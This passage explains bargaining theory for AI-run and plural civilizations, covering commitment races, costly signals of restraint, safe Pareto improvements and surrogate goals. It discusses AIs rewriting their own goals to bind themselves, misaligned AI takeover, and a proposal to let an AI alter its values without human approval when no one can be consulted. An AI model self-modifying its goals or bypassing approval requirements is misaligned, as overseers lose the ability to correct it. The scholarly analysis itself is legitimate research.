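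An example shows why the penalty makes a pledge informative. Suppose backing down would leave a leader with 35 units, and war is worth 30 to a strong leader and 15 to a weak one. Both would back down if pressed. Then suppose a public pledge to stand firm adds a penalty of 10 for retreating, so that backing down is worth 25. The strong leader would now fight. The weak leader would still back down and would be 10 units worse off for having made the pledge. Weak leaders therefore have a reason not to pledge, so others have a reason to believe a leader who does.

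Ashworth and Ramsay (2019), in *Optimal Domestic Constraints in International Crises*, work out which punishments of leaders would serve citizens best. They find that citizens should always punish a leader who starts a crisis and then backs down. Whether they should punish a leader for backing down instead of going to war depends on the status quo and the costs of war.

A more serious objection is that Fearon's model treats the thing in dispute as indivisible, but territory and energy can be split. Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008), in *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises*, find that when the parties can divide it, a moderate pledge no longer separates strong leaders from weak ones, because weak leaders would make the same pledge if it won a larger offer. A strong leader can stand out only by pledging to get so much that the other side would rather fight than concede it. This pledge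 shows that the leader is strong, but the two sides still go to war.

Moderate pledges can still prevent some wars by making it less worthwhile to gamble on the opponent's weakness. Suppose side S offers its opponent a share of 100. War is worth 30 to S, and it is worth 20 to a weak opponent and 40 to a strong one. An offer of 40 always brings peace and leaves S with 60. An offer of 20 leaves S with 80 if the opponent is weak but leads to war if the opponent is strong. If S thinks the opponent is 70 percent likely to be weak, the low offer is worth 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 = 65, so S takes the risk. Now suppose the opponent, weak or strong, has publicly pledged to accept no less than 30 and would suffer badly from breaking the pledge. S's low offer must now be 30, which is worth only 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58. S therefore offers 40 and avoids war, although it has learned nothing about whether its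 opponent is weak or strong.

Two pledges can conflict even when the parties know everything about each other. For example, two AIs that had both rewritten their goals to demand 80 percent would get nothing. *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* (Tarar and Leventoğlu 2009) shows that war becomes a possible equilibrium once both sides use pledges to gain leverage, which Tarar and Leventoğlu see as a reason to negotiate in secret. Their 2005 article suggests that voters may punish broken pledges because doing so gives their leader leverage. If so, the punishment that makes a plural civilization's pledges credible could also lead it to make pledges that conflict with another party's.

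### Promises that are hard to give and hard to withdraw

An assurance has to last, so an outsider would want to know how easily a later government could withdraw it. A veto player is a person or body whose consent is needed to change policy. A treaty is harder to revoke if several veto players must agree before a civilization can leave it, though it is also harder to make if joining requires their consent too.

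Suppose each body independently supports a treaty in 70 percent of years and opposes it in the rest. Joining and leaving the treaty both require all the bodies to agree.

| Number of bodies | Chance that all would join in a given year | Chance that all would leave in a given year | Chance of leaving within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 34% | 2.7% | 56% |
| 6 | 12% | 0.07% | 2% |

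In the middle row, a 2.7 percent yearly chance of reversal compounds over 30 years to 1 − 0.973<sup>30</sup>, or about 56 percent. A treaty between civilizations might have to last far longer. For an even chance of surviving a million years, the yearly risk would have to be below about 7 in 10 million. Twelve of these bodies would keep the risk below that level, but all twelve would agree to join only about once in 72 years. A civilization that plans over millions of years could accept that wait, unless its neighbor was growing stronger in the meantime.

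The calculation favors the plural civilization because it assumes that the bodies change their minds independently, when a war scare could turn all of them against the treaty at once. It also assumes that breaking the treaty requires all of them to consent, which is true only of some promises. Requiring every body to approve an attack makes a promise not to attack safer, but a promise to pay tribute each year is less safe if any one body can withhold the money.

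Putnam calls the second kind of failure involuntary defection, in which a negotiator breaks a promise because people at home will not carry it out. American negotiators once agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to ratify the change. In the mid-1980s, German officials feared that President Reagan could not keep any promise to cut the budget deficit, even a sincere one. Outsiders may struggle to tell inability from bad faith, since a negotiator who wants to cheat can blame the legislature.

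A plural civilization can give up some leverage to become more reliable. After the American Selling Price episode, Congress passed a trade law in 1974 that guaranteed a vote for or against each deal and barred legislators from amending it. Overall, Putnam judges that the American separation of powers strengthens the country's negotiators but makes potential partners warier.

### Restraint before overwhelming power

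Vetoes may not reassure a neighbor that expects to become helpless. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study a similar problem on Earth. Rivals of the United States might fear that advanced AI will give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way indefinitely in every sphere of power. They might attack first to prevent this, even if such an advantage were impossible. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could credibly promise not to use that power to destroy other countries' independence.

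They consider four kinds of costly signal:

- *Tying hands* creates a cost that the sender pays only if it breaks its word, such as the audience cost of a public pledge.
- *Sunk costs* are payments made now, whatever happens later. Mobilizing troops is partly a sunk cost.
- *Installment costs* are payments that fall due later, whatever the sender does. The upkeep of a foreign military base is an example.
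- *Reducible costs* are payments made now that the sender can recover later by behaving as promised. A deposit that it forfeits if it attacks would work this way.

In the model, a rising state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival does not know which. The rival can start a preventive war, in which each side loses *c*, or wait until the rising state has overwhelming power. An aggressive state would then gain *V*<sub>D</sub> by using that power, and the rival would lose *V*<sub>B</sub>, which is larger than *c*. If neither side attacks, both get zero.

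Sunk costs fail in this setting because the aggressive state has more reason to bear them. Suppose *c* is 20 and *V*<sub>D</sub> is 100. A restrained state would bear a cost of up to 20 to avoid the preventive war. An aggressive state would bear up to 120, because it avoids the war and also gains 100 later. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore also deter the restrained one. Installment costs fail for much the same reason, since the state bears them whether or not it attacks.

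Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they change what the aggressive state wants to do once it is strong. The penalty or the lost deposit must be at least as large as *V*<sub>D</sub>, here 100. Both kinds of state then send the signal and behave peacefully, so the rival never learns which kind it faced. A signal can separate the two kinds only in special conditions, such as when an aggressive state would rather fight early than leave its advantage unused.

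A penalty of that size may be impossible to arrange. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Power shift is again a problem, because other countries could do little to punish a state that no longer needed them, and a sum that looks huge today might be trivial to a state that AI had made vastly richer. Patell and Guest do not expect audience costs to vanish, because a country may still prefer being prosperous and well regarded to ruling as a tyrant.

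### When the promiser changes

Standard signaling models assume that a state's aims stay fixed. Patell and Guest allow for a type shift, which is a danger with governments as well as with an AI's copies and successors. New leaders may want different things, and old ones may change their minds as overwhelming power comes within reach. If a restrained state has a probability *p* of becoming aggressive before then, its rival expects to lose *p* × *V*<sub>B</sub> by waiting and *c* by fighting. The rival keeps the peace only if

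*p* ≤ *c* / *V*<sub>B</sub>

Suppose a rival values its independence at 100 and would lose 20 by going to war. It will tolerate up to a 20 percent risk of losing its independence before it chooses to fight. Suppose also that a restrained government has a 2.7 percent chance each year of being replaced by an aggressive one that never gives up power. The cumulative chance of replacement passes 20 percent in the ninth year. If the restrained government's country is ten years from overwhelming power, the rival attacks now, even though it fully trusts the present government.

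The unified AI's supposedly stable goal would reassure a neighbor only if the goal itself were harmless to the neighbor. An AI that wants every galaxy and never changes that goal is already aggressive, so a plural civilization with a 10 percent chance of turning aggressive would be the safer neighbor. The AI would have the advantage if outsiders could verify that its goal gave it no reason to expand at their expense.

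### Removing the option to attack

Patell and Guest also consider *foreclosure guarantees*, steps that would make an attack impossible or very difficult. A country could build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, or that refuse to use them even when their operators ask, but nobody can yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Rivals would also face the same verification problems as with a unified AI, including the possibility of hidden systems. Even a harmless research system might invent something that others could turn into a weapon.

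Each generation of AI would also have to pass the guarantee on to the next. Patell and Guest suggest that a system could refuse to help build any successor that lacks it. This would be technically hard. It could also be dangerous, because people might need to correct an AI's goals later, and the same technique could lock in badly chosen principles.

Their nearer-term proposals mostly add people who could object to an attack, or raise the penalty for ignoring those people's objections. The United States could appoint leaders with a record of restraint, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI systems should behave, and require audits whenever anyone removes those limits. Congress could demand fuller reports on the most secret weapons programs. Regular diplomacy would help a little with type shift, because each meeting gives rivals new evidence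 about a government's aims.

The largest institutional gap is that a president can often use force without asking Congress. Presidents did so in Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018, arguing that the operations fell short of war or "hostilities" in the legal sense. One bill to strengthen consultation covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, so it may not have covered an AI-driven first strike, which might involve no soldiers and end within hours. Secret operations are even harder to control. A veto reassures outsiders only if the people who hold it learn of an operation in time to block it, and the law lets a president limit or delay what Congress learns about secret operations.

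More speculative devices would rely less on people:

- *Escrow* would place valuable assets with a third party. A country could keep many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if it attacked. A powerful aggressor might take the chips back by force, however, and nobody knows how large the deposit should be.
- *Active shields* would be weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would have to make up most of the arsenal, and neither side could be able to fool them about whether an attack had occurred. A simpler lock that disables a missile in certain places would be easier to trust.
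- *Automatic degradation* would disable key systems if their owner struck first. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar structure, since sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the UN Security Council voted otherwise. A false alarm could be disastrous.

Patell and Guest think that no single measure would be enough and that even a combination might fail against a rival certain of both America's future power and its hostility. They are more hopeful about a less certain rival, which a modest signal might keep from attacking. A unified AI could also use escrow or shields. Only a plural civilization could offer a legislature that might refuse to cooperate, but this would add little credibility if machines can fight a war before the legislature meets.

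### One policy for many groups

A plural civilization could try to combine the advantages of both arrangements by having its groups agree on a single policy and giving it to a machine to carry out. The economist John Harsanyi showed that if all the groups have the same beliefs, a policy that maximizes a weighted sum of what they want is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no group could do better without another doing worse. The weights stay fixed, so outsiders would face something much like a single agent with one stable goal.

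*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proves that this changes when the groups have different beliefs. In its example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's color, but Alice is 90 percent sure that it is red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it is green. An even split is worth 20 to each. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to whoever is right about its color, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy before they see the cake.

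No fixed pair of weights can produce that result. Critch and Russell show that each party's weight must change in proportion to how well its beliefs predicted what the machine has observed:

weight of party *i* ∝ *w*<sub>i</sub> × *P*<sub>i</sub>(observations so far)

Here *w*<sub>i</sub> is the party's starting weight and *P*<sub>i</sub> is the probability it gave to those observations, given the machine's actions. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's.

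Small differences in foresight could eventually leave one group in charge. Suppose two groups start with equal weight and ten events occur, each of which the first group had given a 60 percent chance and the second 40 percent. The first group ends up with (0.6 / 0.4)<sup>10</sup>, or about 58, times the weight of the second. The civilization's policy would then in practice serve the first group, though formally it would still serve both.

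The losing group would then want to break the agreement. Critch and Russell note that their contracts help only if the parties remain willing to honor them after the bets are settled, and in their model the parties have no control over the machine once it is running. If the groups kept their vetoes, they could block the shift in weights and so remove the gains that made the contract attractive, but without vetoes they would no longer check one another.

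Under the joint policy, outsiders would see a type shift that follows a rule instead of an unpredictable one. If they could read the policy and knew what each group believed, they could work out how the civilization's priorities would change in response to any given course of events. They still would not know which events would happen, so they might sign a treaty with a civilization of moderates and later face one run by its most hawkish group. The groups could guard against this by writing the treaty into the policy as a rule that holds whatever the weights become. Any group that expected to gain influence and then benefit from breaking the treaty would have to give up that expected benefit.

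## Formal models of commitment races

Even a credible commitment can end in disaster if the other side has made an incompatible one. Some researchers worry that commitment races would rush rational parties into incompatible commitments. Slow institutions might keep a civilization from making this mistake, but they might also leave it vulnerable to a party that commits faster.

### Bullies and cowards

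*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) starts with agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to a credible threat, because it doesn't care how the threat arose and a fight would leave it worse off. Concern for reputation normally limits both behaviors. For example, the agent would refuse to give a bully its lunch money if it expected giving in to invite more bullying. But if the stakes of a single encounter are high enough, they may outweigh that concern.

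When two such agents meet, the one that commits first largely controls what the other does. Each therefore wants to commit as soon as it can, before it has learned much about the other or thought carefully about what to demand. If both commit in ignorance of each other, they may make incompatible demands that neither can withdraw.

In Kokotajlo's sense, which side commits "first" depends on what each knows about the other when it decides, rather than on the date. If one civilization fixes its demand a million years before another, but neither knows anything about the other when it decides, they commit at the same time and their demands may clash. If the later civilization had learned of the earlier one's demand before deciding, it would have committed second and would have had reason to yield. If the earlier civilization instead predicts the later one's demand and adapts to it, the later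 civilization has in effect committed first.

Knowledge can therefore be a disadvantage. A party that studies its rival before committing risks letting the rival commit first, so it has a reason to commit while it knows little, when it is most likely to choose badly.

Kokotajlo argues that even an AI that becomes very intelligent may not avoid the crash, because the same pressure would push it to commit before it was wise enough to see it coming and choose a better commitment. Macé and colleagues, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, add that an AI may not need to be good at avoiding bargaining failures to take over. That would apply to a unified AI, which might have had no equals to bargain with since gaining control of Earth. Macé and colleagues also point out that even arbitrarily capable agents could start from different beliefs, and that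 there may be no single rational way to act.

Another objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could bind itself for life by altering its code, that others would find its commitments easier to believe, and that some AIs would be hard to retaliate against. Still, he is not certain the problem is big. The pressure to commit early also depends on expecting the other side to yield. An early unfair demand would only lead to war with a civilization that would fight over any such demand, whatever its losses.

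### The race as a game

In the earlier dispute over 100 units, where war is worth 30 to each side, suppose each side either locks in a demand for 65 or waits. If only one side commits, the other accepts the remaining 35. If both wait, they split the resource evenly.

| | B commits | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A commits | 30, 30 | 65, 35 |
| A waits | 35, 65 | 50, 50 |

If A were sure that B would commit, A would wait, since 35 is better than 30. If A were sure that B would wait, A would commit, since 65 is better than 50. The game therefore has two equilibria in which one side commits and the other yields, but nothing in it determines which side should yield. It also has a symmetric equilibrium, in which each side commits with a probability *q* that makes the other indifferent between committing and waiting:

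65 − 35*q* = 50 − 15*q*

This gives *q* = 0.75. Both sides then commit, and go to war, 56 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75). Each side's expected payoff is 38.75, compared with the 50 each would have received if both had waited.

Now suppose that one side is a civilization that cannot commit quickly because its legislature has to approve any demand. The other side can lock in 65 without risking a clash, which leaves the civilization with 35. Slow ratification prevents war and raises the combined payoff from 77.5 to 100, but the civilization gets 3.75 less than it would have in the race, while its rival gets 26.25 more.

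The size of the handicap depends on how destructive war is. If the demand is *d* and war is worth *w* to each side, the probability of committing is

*q* = (*d* − 50) / (50 − *w*)

as long as this does not exceed 1. If war destroyed everything, *w* would be 0 and each side would commit only 30 percent of the time. War would follow 9 percent of the time, and each side would expect 45.5. The slow side would still get 35, so its slowness would now cost it 10.5. Slow institutions are thus a greater handicap when war is more destructive, because fast rivals then have good reason to be careful with each other anyway.

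The size of the demand is fixed in this illustration, but players choose it in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025). In each round, two players divide one unit of something valuable. Each player either stays flexible or gives up a small amount of payoff to commit to a demand of at least half. If their demands are incompatible, that round's unit is destroyed. If both stay flexible, an existing division applies.

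If the players meet only once, no player commits to anything less than the whole unit. Committing takes resources, so a player has no reason to commit to its existing share or less. A committed opponent must therefore want more than its own existing share, and any demand above one's own existing share will clash with the opponent's. A moderate demand is thus no safer than demanding everything, and demanding everything wins the most against a flexible opponent.

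Repetition can change this if each agreement becomes the starting point for the next round, because a player who concedes once is then weaker in later rounds. Pei proves that when players are patient and committing reduces their payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which both commit to exactly half in almost every round, though there are also wasteful equilibria. Two civilizations that settle many small disputes along a border might reach an equal split. A single negotiation over a whole galaxy looks more like the game played once, particularly if the loser won't be around to negotiate again.

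### Two fair demands that don't fit together

Parties can make incompatible commitments without being greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that rewrite themselves to resist and punish bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Many years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into all-out war.

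The standards can differ, for example, when A and B must divide 100 units or get nothing, and B has no use for more than 50. With payoffs written as (A, B), the best outcomes they can reach lie on a line from (0, 50) to (50, 50) and then down to (100, 0).

The Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, gives each side 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, here two-thirds, so A gets 66.7 out of a possible 100 and B gets 33.3 out of a possible 50.

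If A claims its Kalai-Smorodinsky share and B claims its Nash share, their claims total 116.7 units, but only 100 are available. Each can sincerely regard the other as the bully. If they swapped standards, A would claim 50 and B 33.3, leaving 16.7 units unclaimed. The claims conflict only when each side holds the standard that favors it, which is quite likely if each chose its standard out of self-interest.

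A plural civilization would probably contain supporters of both standards. That could make it easier for the civilization to ratify either division, unless each group could veto the standard it disliked.

### Refusing to reward threats

A civilization could try to make bullying unprofitable. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) discusses a strategy he calls the Fair Policy, which is to demand a fair share and reject unfair demands in proportion to how unfair they are.

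In the race game, a side with this policy could answer a demand for 65 by yielding 55 percent of the time and fighting otherwise. The demand is then worth 0.55 × 65 + 0.45 × 30 = 49.25 to the rival, slightly less than the 50 it could get by waiting. A rival that knew about the policy would have no reason to make the demand. If it did so anyway, the defender's expected payoff would be 32.75, only 2.25 less than if it always yielded.

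DiGiovanni objects that the rival may choose its demand without considering the defender's policy. The defender ignores the rival's demand when setting its policy because it fears exploitation, and the rival can ignore the defender's policy for the same reason. Suppose the rival believes that 80 percent of civilizations always yield and the rest always fight. A demand for 65 is then worth 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 30 = 58, so the rival locks it in. If it later meets a civilization that fights, both will regret the war, even though the demand was reasonable given the rival's beliefs.

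The Fair Policy would end commitment races if nearly everyone adopted it and agreed on what was fair. DiGiovanni doubts that separately developed AIs would converge in this way, but he doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because a wider range of agents will accept fair ones.

He raises a similar problem for a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Each side starts with the deal it considers fair. If the other side rejects it, the first makes a series of counteroffers, each leaving itself worse off and the other side slightly worse off too. They eventually reach a deal that wastes some value but is better than war, and neither gains by starting with a larger claim.

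DiGiovanni imagines an aligned AI called Friendly and a misaligned one called Clippy. Clippy doesn't mind war very much and is confident that Friendly will back down without this procedure. If Clippy agreed to the procedure, Friendly would no longer fear a ruinous war and might ask for more, so Clippy opts out. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have asked for in circumstances that never arose. A plural civilization might find that especially hard to prove, since its own members might not know how a debate they never held would have ended.

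Some decision theorists hope that AIs could avoid the rush to commit by being *updateless*. Roughly, an updateless agent acts on the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything that weakens its bargaining position, so it doesn't have to bind itself early. DiGiovanni grants that this might prevent careless commitments, if others could verify that the agent worked this way. But two updateless agents would ignore each other's demands, which puts them back in the race game, where each has reason to commit if it expects the other to yield.

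### Making everyone wait

If haste causes the problem, a mandatory delay might help. Under a proposed protocol called Boomerang, parties publish their commitments on a shared register that records when each one arrived. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period, and its maker can withdraw it until then.

The maker of a commitment submits its final decision on whether to withdraw it under seal, and nobody else can read the decision until the period ends. If decisions were public, parties would race to announce that they would not withdraw. Only the party that committed later may make its decision depend on the other's. If both sides have demanded 65, the later one can submit "I withdraw if the earlier commitment stands", and they avoid war.

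The earlier side still gets 65, so the protocol prevents the crash but still rewards speed. Another rule softens this by letting the later side offer a deal that both prefer, such as a payment to the earlier side for withdrawing. Adoption is a bigger problem, because a party that can bind itself outside the register avoids the delay. People on Earth might use a register because everyone else did, but two civilizations meeting for the first time would have no such register. They might not even agree on which had committed first, since the order of distant events can depend on the observer's motion.

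A civilization can use its constitution to delay its own commitments without anyone else's cooperation. Many constitutions require more than one vote before a major change takes effect, which gives a majority time to reconsider. But the delay leaves the rival free to commit at once, so in the race game the civilization with the constitution would be the slow side and would get 35. Two plural civilizations with long delays could come close to the effect of Boomerang if each could see what the other was considering, but a plural civilization facing a unified AI could not count on similar restraint from the AI.

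### A solution and its retraction

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would not need to rush. The post considers civilizations that bargain at a distance by simulating each other. A civilization could refuse to simulate its rival until it had finished thinking and made its own commitment. Both would then commit without seeing the other's demand, and since both would know this, each would aim for a demand compatible with the other's.

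Small errors would not have to be disastrous, either. In the post's example, two sides divide a pie and each commits to taking 51 percent. Each side destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, then destroys a further half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. The process settles at a share *x* for each side, where

*x* = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − *x*)

This gives *x* = 47, so the two sides lose 6 percent of the pie between them instead of all of it.

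Larger errors reduce payoffs much more. If both sides demanded 65 under a rule of the same kind, each would get 5, far less than the 30 that war yields in the race game. With these numbers, the rule does better than war only if both demands are below about 57.

The post's author soon lost confidence in the argument. In a note dated April 13, the author put the chance that the solution works at 75 percent, because a civilization might accidentally imagine its rival accurately while deciding what to commit to. Three days later, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. A civilization could add an exception to its policy and yield to any rival that had made itself immovable before the rival could know about the exception. The civilization would do better against such rivals without encouraging them, since they had not known about the exception. But if civilizations do add it, making oneself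 immovable while ignorant of it may be the winning strategy after all, which would bring back the race. The author still thought that graded punishment might stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

### Keeping the demands and reducing the damage

The parties could make clashes over incompatible demands less harmful instead of preventing such demands. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes several kinds. It was written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs.

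One is simulated conflict, in which the parties bargain as they otherwise would but, if they fail to agree, simulate a war and honor its outcome. In the race game, a real war lowers each side's payoff from 50 to 30, and a simulated war would avoid that loss. If each side still commits 75 percent of the time, its expected payoff rises from 38.75 to 50. The parties don't have to agree on what is fair or who should yield, but they do have to reveal enough about their forces to run the simulation. The loser also has to accept the result, which raises the original commitment problem again.

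*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) gave the first formal account. In its example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts, which may send an army to claim the desert. If both commissions send armies, a devastating war follows. The parliaments cannot predict what the commissions will do, but they can change the commissions' instructions. Each parliament tells its commission to send the country's leader instead of an army, and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as war. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the same one.

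The commissions now face a game with the same structure as before, so they should make the same choices. Choices that would have led to war now lead to two leaders making rival claims in a desert, and nobody is hurt. This result assumes that the commissions never choose an option when another is better whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

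*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a *token game*, in which the players only announce moves and have committed in advance to the outcome of each pair of announcements. Its example is a game of chicken in which the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never concede voluntarily, because it always does better by swerving. But if the players can make payments to each other, they can share the 8 units.

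| Moves | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only the first player announces "dare", for example, the second concedes and receives 3 of the 8 units. If both announce "dare", they crash with a probability of 5 in 12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of −2 each. Every payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the players have the same incentives and should make the same choices.

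The players benefit without having to agree on how the original game would have ended. Such agreement could be hard to reach, because each might expect to dare while the other swerves, or might claim to expect this in order to get a better deal. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show that safe improvements exist in almost every game whose total payoff is not fixed, if the players can sell an outsider a contract that depends on the result. Two civilizations alone in their region of space could pay each other, but they would have no outsider to trade with.

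Some of these arrangements require less access to the other side's code. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that others can check by observing what happened, such as a promise not to use certain weapons. A plural civilization might find these promises easier to offer, because nobody can read its intentions from a program. However, an outsider would learn of a breach only after it had occurred.

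### Threatening something that doesn't matter

Another safe Pareto improvement is the *surrogate goal*. Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

Suppose a civilization fears threats against its inhabited worlds. It builds an AI to negotiate for it and gives the AI the extra goal of preventing anyone from painting a certain dead moon blue. The AI cares about this slightly more than about the worlds. A rival that wants concessions now does at least as well by threatening to paint the moon as by threatening the worlds. If the AI gives in, the rival gets the same concessions. If the AI refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the moon is painted but nobody is killed.

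This works only if the rival believes that the AI would concede as readily to a threat against the moon as to one against the inhabited worlds. A unified AI that can rewrite its goals, and show others that it has done so, seems well placed to make this credible. A plural civilization would have to let a machine give up real territory to protect the color of a moon. A rival might well expect the citizens to overrule the machine, and would then threaten the inhabited worlds instead.

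*Renegotiation* changes less. In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs are deciding what values to give a more powerful successor. One demands a 50 percent share for its own values. The other demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Under renegotiation, both keep their demands, but each proposes that if they fail to agree, they will fight for control without doomsday devices, so they may still go to war but would do less damage.

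### Why a party might refuse, and how it might lose the choice

If a clash does no harm, a party may become more willing to cause one. When simulated war replaces real war in the race game, committing is better than waiting whatever the other side does. If both sides commit, they still get 50 each. But a side that always commits because it relies on the simulation will fight a real war if it meets a committed rival that refuses to take part in the simulation.

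DiGiovanni therefore considers two conditions on a party's demands. Under the first, the party demands no more than it would have if its counterpart had refused to take part. Under the second, it demands no more than it would have if it had known in advance that its counterpart would refuse. A party could meet only the first. For example, it might demand 60 percent whether or not its counterpart takes part, but only because it expected the counterpart to do so. If it had known the counterpart would refuse, it would have demanded 50 percent. Researchers have not settled which condition is necessary.

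Parties may also insist on different safe improvements, which recreates the original bargaining problem as a dispute over which improvement to adopt. DiGiovanni reports that he and his colleagues have found conditions under which each party would want to join the same arrangement and none would end up worse off than if it had fully given in to the others' demands. In the race game, the payoff from a clash would then be at least 35 instead of 30. These conditions are demanding, because the parties must commit independently, be able to verify how each other's commitments would have responded to different commitments, and not expect others to bargain harder against them for being willing to join.

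DiGiovanni thinks that advanced AIs would probably use safe improvements by default, but that early mistakes could rule them out. He calls one danger *incentive lock-out*, in which the parties could still adopt an improvement but no longer have reason to. Surrogate goals may work only if a party adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment. If it fixes its demands first, it may set them too high because it knows that later threats will target something it doesn't value.

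The other danger is *implementation lock-out*, in which a party can no longer make the change. Suppose developers forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, as a precaution against misalignment. If a war then kills all the humans, nobody is left to approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult anyone. A plural civilization would be especially likely to write such prohibitions, since its groups would want to stop one another from altering a shared AI. But it would also have more people who might notice the problem in time.

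Conditional commitments don't remove the danger of haste, either. DiGiovanni describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent, which the other can verify only after a delay. Both may therefore do so before either sees what the other has done. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if the two conflict, but it may fear that the other would exploit this promise by demanding more. Between civilizations many light-years apart, the delay would last at least several years.

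### One fast decision-maker or many

A unified AI can lock in a demand almost immediately, and no one can veto the commitment if the AI has overestimated how readily strangers yield. But it also has no rivals at home pressuring it to commit quickly. Since the race depends on what each side has learned, it could put off thinking in detail about possible rivals until it had worked out a good bargaining policy, and it might have hundreds of millions of years to do so before contact. Much would depend on how it came to power, because an AI that had beaten its rivals on Earth by making ruthless commitments might still be bound by them.

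The time a plural civilization takes to decide may matter less than the race game suggests. A civilization approaching from 100 million light-years away at 99 percent of the speed of light would become visible about a million years before it arrived, and even a very slow legislature could ratify a position in that time. The greater weakness is that outsiders may be able to predict the debate. If they expect the legislature to prefer 35 units to a war, they can commit to demanding 65 before it votes. The civilization could reduce this risk by adopting a standing policy long before contact, such as fighting 45 percent of the time over a demand for 65, which would also give critics a long time to look for mistakes in the policy.

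A slow legislature restrains a civilization only if nobody can commit without its approval. A faction with its own powerful AI could irreversibly commit a fleet to enforcing a demand before the others could stop it. Suppose 20 factions have this ability and each has an independent 5 percent chance of using it recklessly. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single ruler who is equally likely to be reckless. The most overconfident faction could start a war that the other 19 opposed.

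The factions might also race against one another. A faction thinking only of its domestic rivals could bind its AI to punish anyone who demands more than a third of the faction's resources, and the commitment would still be in force when outsiders arrived. The other factions could weaken the threat by disowning it and offering to help disarm the AI. But they would have to discover the commitment in time and be able to undo it, and a faction that wanted outsiders to believe its commitment would have made it very hard to undo.

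A plural civilization could give one body exclusive control over the means of making demands irrevocable, while its factions continued to disagree about what to demand. This would remove much of the danger from factions, but whoever captured the body could commit the whole civilization as quickly as a unified AI could commit itself. Requiring several groups to approve each commitment would guard against capture, but it would again make the civilization slow to commit.

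## Arguments about whether human values help or hurt in bargaining

A reckless faction is dangerous because of how a civilization divides power, whatever the faction values. One way to isolate the effect of values is to compare two single AIs that are equally strong, fast and easy to read, one aligned with human values and the other wanting paperclips.

Kokotajlo raised the comparison in *The Commitment Races problem*. If an aligned AI ended up fighting other value systems, he wrote, "We'd wish we built a paperclip maximizer instead." He said he held his claims weakly, and he did not claim that disastrous commitments were the default outcome, though by September 2020 he thought the problem was among the most important to think about.

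The remark doesn't follow from the race argument alone, because a paperclip maximizer would face the same pressure to commit early. It holds only if the aligned AI would fight more often than the maximizer, or if its wars would be worse by human standards.

Suppose people value the aligned AI's future at 100 if it stays at peace and at −900 if it goes to war, because its enemies attack what people care about. They value a universe of paperclips at 0 in either case. If the chance of war is *p*, the aligned AI's expected value is 100(1 − *p*) − 900*p*, which is negative when *p* is above 10 percent. If war left a value of 0 instead, the aligned AI would never be the worse choice. The claim that a paperclip maximizer could be the better choice therefore depends on wars that are much worse than an empty universe. Nobody has data on how likely or how bad such wars would be. The arguments on both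 sides come from imagined scenarios, though some are partly based on evidence about people.

### Four causes of conflict

Researchers who study conflict between AI systems trace it to four causes. The first two, private information and the inability to commit, come from Fearon. The third is miscoordination, as when a commitment race ends in incompatible demands. The fourth is a preference for conflict itself, such as spite.

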